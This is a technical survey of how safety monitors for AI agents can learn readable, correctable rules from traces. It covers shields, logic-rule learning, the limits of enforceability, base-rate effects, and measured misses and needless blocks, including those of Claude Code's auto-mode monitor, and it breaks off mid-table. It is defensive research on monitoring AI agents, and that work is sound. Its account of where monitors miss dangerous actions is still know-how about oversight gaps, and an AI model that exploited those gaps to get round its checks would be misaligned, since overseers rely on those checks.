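# Learning Safety Rules That People Can Read and Correct from the Experience of AI Agents

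## Safety monitors, dangerous states and the forms a learned rule can take

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI agent and flags or blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. An agent is any program that acts step by step on an environment to reach a goal, such as a language model that runs commands on a computer or the controller of a robot. At each step, the agent is in a state (for example, which files exist or how far away the next car is), takes an action and gets a result. The recorded sequence of states, actions and results from one run is a trace. Traces accumulate wherever agents are used, and people often label them, if only by approving or refusing the actions an agent proposes. Research on learned safety rules studies whether a monitor can learn what is dangerous from these records and express it as logic rules that people can read and, where they are wrong, correct.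 The usual alternative is an opaque classifier, a neural network or prompted language model that returns a verdict or score without a readable rule that determines it.

Monitors that rely on a language model's judgement are already in everyday use. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made one the default for individual and team subscribers to its programming agent, Claude Code. Until then users had reviewed commands by hand, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97%. In a trial, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command partway through a session. Of these testers, 143 refused the command, while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so the comparison may overstate the monitor's advantage.

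A shield is a monitor that gives, for each state, the set of actions the agent is allowed to take. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe placing it either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks each chosen action and replaces the unsafe ones. Either way, it should interfere as little as possible. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) address what happens after an action is blocked. They split a full safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy that supplies a safer action, and a scheme for switching between the agent and the fallback. Most safeguards for language models have only the monitor and simply refuse, which doesn't help when, for example, a car is moving quickly toward an obstacle.

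### Failed states and dangerous states

A monitor that recognised only harm would always act too late to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while everything still looks normal. In a failed state, the harm has already happened, such as when the car has gone over the edge or a file has been lost. In a dangerous state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action available to the agent carries too much risk. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which calls failed states "unsafe", also defines safe states, where any action is acceptable, and critical states, where only some actions are. The user decides how much risk is too much.

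In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 one step later, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps. Position 5 is therefore a dangerous state. The action to block is keeping speed at position 3, where braking can still prevent the collision.

A learner has to find the dangerous states as well as the failed ones, and the dangerous ones are harder to find. A crash is easy to see in a trace, but a dangerous state looks ordinary. It is dangerous because the agent has no good next move, and that depends on the agent. A car with better brakes, for example, has fewer dangerous states. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove under idealised assumptions that a method which learns from careful drivers avoiding a tree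 recovers the states from which a crash is inevitable, not the position of the tree. A constraint learned on one vehicle may therefore be wrong for another.

The distinction also applies to software. For a shopping assistant, Pandya and colleagues define failure as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. An assistant that had committed its user to payments it could not cancel would be in a dangerous state even while the balance was still above that threshold.

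### Six runs and four learners

Suppose an agent's job is to free disk space, and reviewers have labelled six of its runs, each one action long. A programmer has supplied three predicates, which are named yes-or-no properties of a state or action.

| Run | Action | Deletes? | Temporary file? | Backed up? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the only copy of a report | no | no | no | safe |
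| 2 | Deletes a cache file | yes | yes | no | safe |
| 3 | Deletes a draft that has a backup | yes | no | yes | safe |
| 4 | Deletes a temporary file that has a backup | yes | yes | yes | safe |
| 5 | Deletes the only copy of a report | yes | no | no | dangerous |
| 6 | Deletes the only copy of a video archive | yes | no | no | dangerous |

Inductive logic programming (ILP) looks for the simplest rules that, with given background facts, cover the positive examples (the dangerous runs) and exclude the negative ones. From this table it would return one logic rule, a statement built from predicates with "and", "or" and "not":

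*An action is dangerous if it deletes a file, and the file is not temporary, and the file is not backed up.*

The rule needs all three conditions. Without the first, it would flag run 1; without the second, run 2; and without the third, run 3. If run 3 had been missing from the data, the simplest rule would have been the shorter "deletes and not temporary", which blocks the harmless deletion of backed-up drafts. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use almost exactly that shorter rule as an example in their paper on *AutoSpec*, a system that refines safety rules for language-model agents.

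A decision-tree shield would take the file as the state and list the allowed actions at its leaves. The tree first checks whether the file is temporary. If it is, the agent may open or delete it. If not, the tree checks whether a backup exists. The agent may then open the file, but may delete it only if there is a backup. This is the same content as the logic rule, but a reader can find the permitted actions for a particular file by following a single path.

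Constraint learning infers what is forbidden from the behaviour of agents that already avoid it. It would use only runs 1 to 4, which record careful users, and it would need to know what those users wanted. Suppose they wanted to free as much disk space as possible, yet deleted every sort of file except the largest, which were neither temporary nor backed up. A more rewarding path that nobody takes is probably off limits, so the learner would mark deletions of files that are neither temporary nor backed up as a forbidden region. This inference can easily forbid too much or too little. If the users had never come across a backed-up draft, the region might have grown to include deletions of backed-up drafts too. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method that learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects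 it, so one careless user could keep the method from learning it.

An opaque classifier would return a number, say 0.96 for run 6 and 0.07 for run 2, and the monitor would block anything above a threshold. It may do well on subtle cases that no predicate in the table describes. But if it scores a harmless deletion at 0.71, the engineer has no condition to remove. The engineer can add examples, reword a prompt or move the threshold, but any of these may also change its verdicts on other actions.

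### Where the three families came from

The theory behind ILP is older than its name. In *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) trace much of it to Plotkin's 1971 work on how to generalise logical statements, and credit Shapiro (1983) with major advances in learning programs in the logic language Prolog. Quinlan's 1990 FOIL system extended decision-tree learning to rules about relations between things, and Muggleton founded the field in 1991. Scientists adopted ILP early because they could read what it produced. In 1992, King and colleagues used it to learn rules for telling from chemical structure which of two drugs is more active. Researchers have only very recently applied ILP to the safety rules of language-model agents. Ma and colleagues believe their tool is the first to refine such rules from agents' traces.

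Decision-tree shields combine tree learning with formal verification. Statisticians had tree-learning methods by the 1960s, but the algorithms in common use today build on CART (Breiman and colleagues, 1984) and ID3 (Quinlan, 1986). *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these algorithms split the data greedily, one question at a time, until a group is ready for a prediction. Shields came from the formal verification of hardware and other systems that respond continuously to inputs. Bloem and colleagues introduced them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), arguing that even a complex system tends to have few critical properties, which are fairly easy to specify. Alshiekh and colleagues then brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Engineers compute such a shield from a model of the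 environment and usually store it as a huge lookup table, which Rieder and colleagues consider almost as hard to understand as the neural network it guards. Turning the table into one tree does not help much, because a shield must record every permitted action in each state, while a controller needs only one, and the tree grows too large to read. Rieder and colleagues use a hierarchy of small trees instead.

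Constraint learning grew out of a question in control theory. Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given controller was optimal for, and Ng and Russell posed the same question for reinforcement learning in 2000. Many objectives explain the same behaviour; if every outcome is worth zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used a probabilistic method that allows for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal. Chou and colleagues (2018), and then Scobee and Sastry, took the goal as known and tried to infer only what the demonstrator was avoiding. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the usual procedure on a grid. The algorithm plans the shortest path to the goal, compares it with the expert's detour, marks as forbidden the part of its path that the expert never visited, and plans again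 until the two paths match.

### Counting errors when danger is rare

On a test set, precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.

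Take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 100 false alarms. Precision is 9 out of 109, or 8%, and F1 is about 0.15. Now run the same monitor on 5,000 dangerous and 5,000 harmless actions. It makes 4,500 catches and raises 50 false alarms, so precision is 99% and F1 is 0.94. The monitor has not changed at all. (The plain percentage of correct verdicts is worse than useless for this purpose: a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on the original 10,000.)

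In general, if a fraction π of cases is dangerous, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a detector of failing language-model agents. In the test pool, 87% of runs had failed, and precision was at least 0.97. At 63% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, the same detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict an agent's misconduct before it happens, avoids this by computing precision as if 8% of cases were bad. None of the models caught at least three quarters of the bad cases while keeping precision at 0.70 or higher.

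A monitor with low precision can still be useful if its false alarms do little harm. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, as in the worked case, only about one block in six would be justified. But a mistaken block usually just makes the agent retry once, and users may hardly notice. The 17% miss rate is more worrying, and also less certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

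### Accuracy, coverage and comprehension

Precision, recall and F1 together measure a rule's accuracy, which readability does not guarantee. The expert-written rules that Ma and colleagues started from in their household-robot tests were easy to read but caught about a third of the unsafe runs. Learned rules can go wrong by fitting a coincidence. Suppose both files lost in runs 5 and 6 were in a Documents folder, and none of the temporary files were. A rule against deleting anything in that folder without a backup would fit all six runs, but it would let the agent delete the only copy of a database stored somewhere else. A reader has a fair chance of spotting this flaw, which checking the rule against the six labels would not reveal.

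Coverage is the share of the dangers an agent may meet, or of the safety requirements people place on it, that a monitor's rules can express. It differs from recall, which is measured only on the dangers somebody thought to include in a test set. An agent can destroy a report by overwriting it with an empty file, and no combination of the three predicates in the example can detect this. Similarly, a deletion rule in *AutoSpec* misses files that the agent removes through a particular Python function. The system can repair the rule by adding a branch, but only because its library has a predicate for that function.

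Comprehension is a person's measured ability to say correctly what a rule will allow or forbid. To test it, one could show someone the file rule and ask whether the agent may delete a cache file that has no backup (it may). A person can call the rule clear and still get this wrong, and longer rules and bigger trees give more room for such mistakes. Cropper and Dumančić recall a stricter standard that Michie set in 1988, that a learned rule should measurably improve the performance of the person who receives it.

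These rules depend on accurate predicates. If "backed up" comes out true for a corrupt backup, the rule will read correctly but the file will still be lost. Someone also has to supply the predicates. Ma and colleagues use 16 to 24 per domain, each a small piece of program code. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, require the user to write a function that translates the agent's raw observations into the variables of the shield's model. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule language for language-model agents, users can write the predicates themselves or have a language model write the code. People can inspect that code, but if a neural network has to evaluate a predicate such as "the user would miss this file" each time, they can read the rule but not how the network decides whether the predicate is true.

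Anthropic's monitor comes close to this arrangement. A language model applies more than twenty block rules written in plain language, along with exceptions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly recognised the dangerous act but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it recognised that a command would overwrite shared version history, but treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission for the overwrite. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

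## What can be proved about safety rules learned from experience

Under the right assumptions, a learned rule can be proved never to permit a harmful action, and the algorithm that learns it is simple enough to run by hand. The algorithm comes from research on planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions in advance. The program needs to know each action's preconditions, the conditions that must hold for the action to work. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. These agents can't learn by trial and error, so they learn only from traces of earlier successful runs, perhaps with a person at the controls. The same method produces a safety rule if "successful" means that the action did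 no harm. Unlike constraint learning, it needs no information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Striking out conditions

The learner starts with the strictest possible rule for each action, which requires every predicate to be both true and false, so no state satisfies it. For each state in which the action succeeded, the learner then removes every condition that was false in that state, because an action cannot require a condition that was false when it succeeded.

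Suppose an agent installs updates on a server, and a programmer has supplied four predicates. That makes eight candidate conditions, since each predicate might have to be true or might have to be false. Three updates have gone well:

| Update | Backup exists? | Server idle? | Night? | Weekday? | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | backup, idle, night, weekday |
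| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | backup, idle, weekday |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | backup, weekday |

The final rule permits an update only if a backup exists and it is a weekday. If updates need only the backup, this rule is safe but too strict. It blocks every weekend update because none of the three updates took place on a weekend.

The safety proof takes a few lines. A real requirement held every time the action succeeded, so the learner never strikes it out. The final list therefore contains all the real requirements, perhaps along with some needless ones. Any state that satisfies the whole list satisfies the real requirements too. This is as true after three runs as after three thousand. (After no runs at all, the learner permits nothing, which is safe but useless.)

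*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) proved that no safe learner can permit more actions from the same traces. The three updates don't rule out that weekend updates fail, so a learner that dropped the "weekday" condition could permit an update that fails. To guarantee safety, a learner therefore has to refuse some actions that would have been safe.

The algorithm also learns each action's effects, which are the conditions that were false before the action and true afterwards. It can miss an effect only if the condition was already true before every observed run. In that case the condition is still on the list of requirements, so the monitor permits the action only when the condition is already true, and missing the effect makes no difference.

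These guarantees rest on four assumptions: the same action in the same state always has the same result, the learner sees every relevant fact, the predicates can express the real requirements, and those requirements are joined by "and". If updates also need a valid licence and no predicate records licences, the monitor will permit updates that fail. If results vary, one lucky success can make the learner discard a real requirement. One mislabelled run can do the same. Juba and colleagues expect the method to extend to random recording errors when the error rates are known or are equal for all predicates, though safety would then hold only with high probability. If the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and unequal, safe learning appears to be impossible, because the learner could not tell a real requirement that was sometimes misrecorded from a condition that merely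 tends to be present.

The disk-cleaning agent from the previous section should delete a file only if it is temporary *or* backed up, and no list of conditions joined by "and" can express that rule. The agent's three harmless deletions were a cache file with no backup, a draft with a backup, and a temporary file with a backup. The cache file eliminates the conditions "not temporary" and "backed up", and the draft eliminates "temporary" and "not backed up". No conditions remain, so the monitor would permit every deletion, including that of the only copy of a report.

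Juba and colleagues address this by starting with short "or" statements. Four such statements combine the two predicates, and the three deletions rule out all of them except "temporary or backed up", which is exactly right. But the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of predicates. With 20 predicates, about as many as Ma and colleagues use per domain, there are 760 two-part statements and 9,120 three-part ones, and ruling out the needless ones takes more traces.

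### How many runs are enough

More runs make the rules less strict. The 2017 algorithm learned about each combination of objects separately, so seeing a truck drive from A to B taught it nothing about driving from B to C. The 2021 version learns one rule for "move", with placeholders for the truck and the places, and the number of traces it needs does not depend on how many trucks or places there are. Juba and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

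m ≥ (1/ε) × (2S ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rules then allow the agent to solve all but a fraction ε of new problems from the same source. S measures the size of the rule language. To find it, take each predicate with each action, and count the ways to fill the predicate's slots with objects of the right type that the action involves.

The example is a delivery problem with two predicates, "truck is at place" and "package is on truck". The actions are moving a truck from one place to another, loading a package and unloading it. "Truck is at place" fits "move" in two ways (origin and destination) and fits "load" and "unload" in one way each. "Package is on truck" fits only "load" and "unload", in one way each. That makes six ways in total, so S = 6. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 20 × (12 × 1.099 + 2.996), or 324 traces.

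The formula comes from counting the sets of rules that could be wrong. For each of the S combinations, an action may require the predicate to be true, require it to be false or not mention it, and its effects have the same three options. That makes 3^(2S) possible sets of rules, or 531,441 in the example. If a set of rules is too strict for more than a fraction ε of runs, the chance that m independent runs all fail to expose it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Multiplying this by the number of sets bounds the chance that any such set goes undetected. Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

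The 5% for ε limits the share of problems that the agent cannot solve because its rules are too strict, and the 5% for δ is the risk of an unlucky sample. Neither is a probability of harm, and the safety proof does not depend on the number of traces. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises the requirement only to 402 traces, while cutting ε to 1% instead raises it to 1,618.

These are worst-case numbers. In tests on twelve standard planning domains, the algorithm recovered the exact rules from one trace in eleven domains and from two traces in the twelfth. But those domains come with exactly the right predicates, and an agent's logs do not.

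### Conditions on quantities

Many dangers depend on quantities such as speed or distance. Suppose a car has safely kept its speed on three occasions: at 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres ahead, at the same speed with a gap of 60 metres, and at 20 metres per second with a gap of 60 metres. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, N-SAM, that plots such observations as points and permits the action only inside the smallest convex region containing them, in this case a triangle. If the real limits are linear inequalities, the true safe region is also convex, so every point in the triangle is safe. N-SAM would permit keeping speed at 12 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres. It would forbid keeping speed at 10 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres, even though more room can only help, because the observations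 don't establish that a larger gap is safe.

N-SAM forbids an action until it has at least n + 1 affinely independent observations, where n is the number of quantities. For two quantities, that means three points not all on one line; for three, it means four points not all on one plane. The requirement is a serious handicap if there are many quantities or the agent always acts in similar circumstances. An improved version, N-SAM*, works within the line or plane that the observations span, so after one observation it permits the action only at exactly the observed values. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can permit more from the same data.

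Some conditions are provably impossible to learn safely, even one as simple as x ≤ y. Learning a condition safely means never permitting a wrong action and, with enough data, only rarely being too strict. This can be impossible because safe observations may lie along a curve, so that each new one falls outside the region spanned by the earlier ones. Separate limits on each quantity, such as "speed is at most 20", are learnable. An engineer who suspects that the difference between x and y matters can therefore supply it as a separate quantity, which makes the condition learnable.

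### Pessimistic and optimistic rules

The strike-out method does not use failures. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) uses them to narrow a version space, the set of all rules consistent with the data. Listing every rule in this set would be impractical, so the algorithm keeps only the two extremes. The pessimistic model permits an action only if every consistent rule would, which gives the same rule as striking out. The optimistic model permits an action if any consistent rule would. The algorithm loosens the pessimistic model after successes and tightens the optimistic model after failures.

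After the three successful updates, the pessimistic model requires a backup and a weekday, and the optimistic model requires nothing. Suppose a weekday update without a backup now goes wrong. Of the pessimistic model's two conditions, only the backup was missing, so the optimistic model now requires one too. The models now disagree only about weekend updates with a backup. A monitor could permit updates that both models permit, block those that both forbid, and refer the rest to a person. Aineto and Scala suggest, speculatively, that a learner should look for new examples where the models disagree. Given enough successes and failures, the two models converge on the true rule.

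The version space can also reveal a problem with the set-up. In the disk-cleaning example, the three harmless deletions leave only the rule with no conditions. The first deletion that destroys an only copy contradicts that rule, leaving the version space empty. An empty version space means that either the data contain errors or the candidate rules do not include the correct rule, but it does not show which. The strike-out method would have kept permitting every deletion. However, the version space exposes the problem only after a harmful run, real or simulated.

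### A ceiling on fixed sets of rules

A simple counting argument limits what a fixed number of narrow rules can catch. Suppose each rule catches one pattern of danger and every dangerous run shows exactly one pattern. A monitor with n rules then catches at most n patterns, and it does best if these are the commonest. If the patterns' shares of all dangerous runs, from largest to smallest, are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

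recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, proves a limit for rules that forbid a particular action within a few steps of a particular trigger. Each rule covers one pattern of failure, so a set of rules can catch at most the combined share of the same number of most common patterns. Suppose an agent can lose data in ten ways, which account for 30%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 8%, 6%, 6%, 4%, 4% and 4% of losses. Three rules can catch at most 60% of losses, and it takes eight to catch more than 90%. If there were 1,000 equally common patterns, eight rules would catch 0.8%. More training data would help to choose the right patterns but could not raise the limit. In Zhang's test on eight language models, one fixed set of eight rules caught between 6% and 75% of dangerous runs, and did worst on the models whose dangerous runs were most varied.

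The ceiling depends mainly on the premise that each rule catches one pattern, which fails for rules with general predicates. The rule against deleting files that are neither temporary nor backed up applies equally to a report, a video archive and a database, so it would cover several patterns if each kind of file counted as one. A rule against any action that "destroys the only copy" of a file would cover overwriting as well as deletion. If each of three rules covered three of the ten patterns above, the ceiling would rise from 60% to 96%.

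The limit on what a set of rules can cover depends on the vocabulary as much as on the number of rules, and how much real vocabularies can cover is an empirical question. More general predicates cover more cases but are harder to evaluate correctly.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a correct rule only if it can act on it in time. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a monitor that must decide on each action before it happens and cannot undo it afterwards. The monitor must block every violation and never interfere with a run that complies with the policy. Assuming that all predicates are accurate, Ray proves that the monitor can do both for exactly those policies whose every violation becomes definite at a particular step, provided it has the right kind of memory to recognise that step. Examples include "send nothing after the user withdraws access"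 and a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, which requires the monitor to keep a running total for each recipient.

A monitor that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce the policy "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, yet there is no step at which it is definitely too late. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but only where payments can be delayed. It is often easier to change the policy to "confirm before paying," which is enforceable.

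A careless correction might leave a set of rules unable to block anything, so a program that checks for this would be useful. Ray also shows that no such program can work in every case if the rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up and be tested for zero. The check is possible for a more limited language that still covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn access.

A monitor that relies on a fallible predicate, such as "this email contains personal data", has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Ray shows that for any given miss rate, the available information sets a minimum false-alarm rate. This limit applies to every method that uses the same information, including readable rules and opaque classifiers.

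An opaque classifier can also have a guarantee, but it is statistical. Engineers use known dangerous examples to set the classifier's threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of future dangers, provided they resemble those examples. Ray tried this with 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them dangerous. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. Each trial used half of the dangerous examples, fewer than the 19 the method needs to certify that rate. At a target of 10%, one judge missed only 1% of the dangerous instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

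### Blocked actions leave no evidence

Once a monitor enforces the rule about server updates, the agent never installs an update at a weekend. Every new trace then satisfies all the conditions on the list, so none can be removed. The needless "weekday" condition will stay unless evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a person overriding the monitor or an agent running without it. The version-space method has the same problem, because a blocked action counts as neither a success nor a failure. A wrongly permitted action, by contrast, has a bad outcome that people can learn from.

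Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. The learner sees apples one at a time and can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, just as a monitor can find out whether an action is unsafe only by permitting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, work out how many mistakes a learner must make over T decisions, where tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one each count as one mistake.

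Suppose first that there are endlessly many kinds of action and exactly one is dangerous. The monitor can permit everything until something goes wrong and then block that kind, which costs one mistake. Now suppose that exactly one kind is harmless. If the monitor learned the truth about every action, it could block everything until it wrongly blocked the harmless kind, and again it would make one mistake. But if blocked actions reveal nothing, it has to permit some actions as experiments, and the expected number of mistakes grows with √T. Raman and colleagues cite an upper bound by Helmbold and colleagues,

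expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋),

where M₊ and M₋ are the most harmful approvals and needless blocks, respectively, that a learner with full feedback would make. In this example M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, so the bound is 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, compared with one under full feedback.

Missing feedback therefore slows learning but does not prevent it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable with full feedback is also learnable with one-sided feedback, even by a learner that makes no random choices. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner may choose which case to judge next, but it still gets no feedback on the cases it refuses. The theory gives a needless block and a harmful action the same weight, which is a problem for safety. Where harm is irreversible, it is better to run the experiments in a simulator or have a person review a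 sample of the blocked actions.

Ray's paper proves that analysing unblocked runs alone cannot determine how many needless blocks a monitor will make in use, because an agent may change its behaviour after a block. The paper constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and whose monitors give identical scores. After a block, one system carries on safely, while the other may propose a new violation. Preventing every violation therefore takes more needless blocks in the second system (twice as many, on average, if each risky proposal has an even chance of being a violation). Measuring this difference requires running the agent with the monitor switched on. The paper does not prove that needless blocks persist.

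*AgentGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for coding agents, reports a comparison of this kind. Three reviewers compared 300 runs with the behaviour of the same agent without the monitor. In 129 runs the monitor prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all its harmless work. In 55 of the 300 runs the agent left harmless and feasible work undone, and in 26 of those 55 there was no gain in safety because the monitor had not prevented an abnormal action.

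## Simulation experiments with inductive logic programming

Unlike the strike-out method, which keeps every condition that the data have not ruled out, ILP adds a condition only when the examples require one. This lets it generalise from a handful of cases and learn rules containing "or", but nothing proves that the resulting rules are safe. Only experiments can show how well the rules work, and researchers have run most of these experiments in small simulated worlds.

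### The learning task

An ILP learner receives background facts B, positive examples E⁺ (here the dangerous cases), negative examples E⁻ (the harmless ones) and a description of the rules it may use. The learner searches for a set of rules H that is complete, meaning that B and H together imply every positive example, and consistent, meaning that they imply no negative example. With ⊨ for "implies", the two conditions are

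B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The learner gives priority to short rules because a list describing each past accident in full detail would meet both conditions but be useless for predicting the next one. The user also limits the form of the rules through a mode bias, which lists the predicates that may appear in a rule's conclusion and in its conditions. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes the mode bias for a learner called ILASP. Users often set a maximum rule length because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with length.

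The monitor blocks more actions if the learner leaves a condition out of a danger rule, but fewer if the learner leaves out a whole rule, so short rules are not necessarily cautious.

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns rules in answer set programming, a logic language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or". Given some facts and rules, a solver works out the answer sets, which are minimal sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. In this language, "not backed up" is true whenever the solver cannot derive that a backup exists, so a gap in the backup records would make the disk-cleaning agent's monitor block a harmless deletion. But a rule that flags moves into holes would not flag a move into a hole that is missing from the records.

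### A grid with holes

Suppose an agent moves around a grid of four columns, numbered from the west, and four rows, numbered from the south. There are holes at column 2, row 3 and at column 4, row 2. The traces contain eight moves:

| Move | From column | From row | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | east | falls |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | north | falls |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | east | falls |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | east | safe |
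| 5 | 2 | 1 | north | safe |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | east | safe |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | north | safe |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | north | safe |

The background facts give the location of each hole and the cell that lies next to each cell in each direction. The learner tries short rules first. "Every move is unsafe" covers the three falls but also the five safe moves, so it is inconsistent. "A move is unsafe if the agent's own cell is a hole" covers none of the falls, so it is incomplete. With two conditions, the learner finds a rule that passes both tests:

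`unsafe(Cell, Direction) :- next(Cell, Direction, Next), hole(Next).`

In English, a move is unsafe if the next cell is a hole. The capitalised words are variables, so the rule covers any cell and any direction.

Rules about coordinates can fit the same data. If the rules can name only exact columns, rows and directions, the shortest set that fits has three rules and six conditions in total. It forbids every move from row 3, moving east from column 3, and moving north from column 2, row 2. The learner favors short rules, so it correctly excludes this set.

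Another example is a grid of ten columns and ten rows, with ten holes placed at random so that none touches an edge or another hole. Each hole can be entered from four neighbouring cells, so 40 moves are unsafe. Given the facts about the new grid, the learned rule flags exactly those 40. The coordinate rules flag the same 48 moves wherever the holes are, so they would catch about six of the 40 by chance.

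This success depends on the data as well as the method. If move 1 had been the only recorded fall, the rule "any move from row 3 is unsafe" would have fitted all the data with a single condition, and the learner would have selected it over the correct rule. The engineer could prevent this by leaving coordinates out of the mode bias or by collecting traces from several grids. Neither change would help if the agent had no way to detect a hole before stepping into it.

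Real records also contain errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a form of ILASP that attaches a penalty to each example. The learner may leave examples uncovered, and it minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties for uncovered examples. Suppose somebody wrongly records a safe move from row 4 as a fall. The correct rule has three parts, counting its conclusion. Adding "any move from row 4 is unsafe" would cover the faulty record but lengthen the rules by two parts. The learner therefore ignores the record if its penalty is 1, but adds the false rule if the penalty is 10.

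The same calculation applies to a true record of a rare danger. If the agent fell through a trapdoor in row 4, a low penalty would make the learner ignore the only evidence of the trapdoor. ILASP reports how many examples its rules leave uncovered, so a person could look at those examples before discarding them.

### Rules learned from a planner's runs

The rules learned in the most thorough of these experiments were mainly for acting well rather than for staying safe. Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, studied agents that cannot see everything and must act on probabilities. In one task, the agent crosses a grid to collect rocks, some valuable and some worthless. It can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less reliable the further away the rock is. In the other task, a version of Pac-Man, the agent eats food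 pellets and avoids ghosts that it can detect only when they are nearby.

The training data came from POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. Meli and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each task, with 32,768 simulations per decision, and kept the runs with above-average scores. For the rock task, that left 492 runs containing 8,487 steps. Each step became a training example. If the planner moved north when it estimated an 80% chance that rock 1 was valuable, the rules should derive "north" and no other action from that estimate.

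This treatment of the other actions suits a planner better than a safety monitor, because an action the planner rejected as slightly less rewarding counts the same as one that would have been disastrous. ILASP can learn strict prohibitions from examples of what must never happen, but Meli and colleagues left such examples out because experts usually have to supply them.

ILASP took about six minutes to search some 29,500 possible rules for the rock task. Among the rules it found were these:

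- Pick up the target rock if the agent is standing on it and is at least 90% sure that it is valuable.
- Check the rock underfoot if the agent is at most 80% sure.
- Leave once at least a quarter of the rocks have been picked up and some remaining rock is between five and eight cells away.

The upper limit of eight cells makes little sense, since a rock nine cells away is an even better reason to leave. The limit is presumably an accident of the training runs, and a reader can spot it at once. For Pac-Man, ILASP found a single rule: move in a direction if there is no wall and the chance of a ghost within six cells is at most 50%. That is reasonable for a player who needs to keep eating, but few people would accept a safety rule that allowed a 50% chance of meeting the hazard.

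The planner initially favored the actions the rules recommended in its simulations, but it could still try others. On the rock task, POMCP with the rules and 1,024 simulations scored as well as POMCP alone with 32,768, and took about 0.1 seconds per move instead of 1 second. Meli and colleagues then applied the rules to harder tasks without relearning them. They also tried the rules in DESPOT, a planner that examines fewer possible futures and depends more on a default way of acting.

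| Harder task | Planner | Score without rules | With learned rules | With hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rocks on a 20 × 20 grid (training: 4 rocks, 12 × 12) | POMCP | 9.83 | 13.99 | 16.32 |
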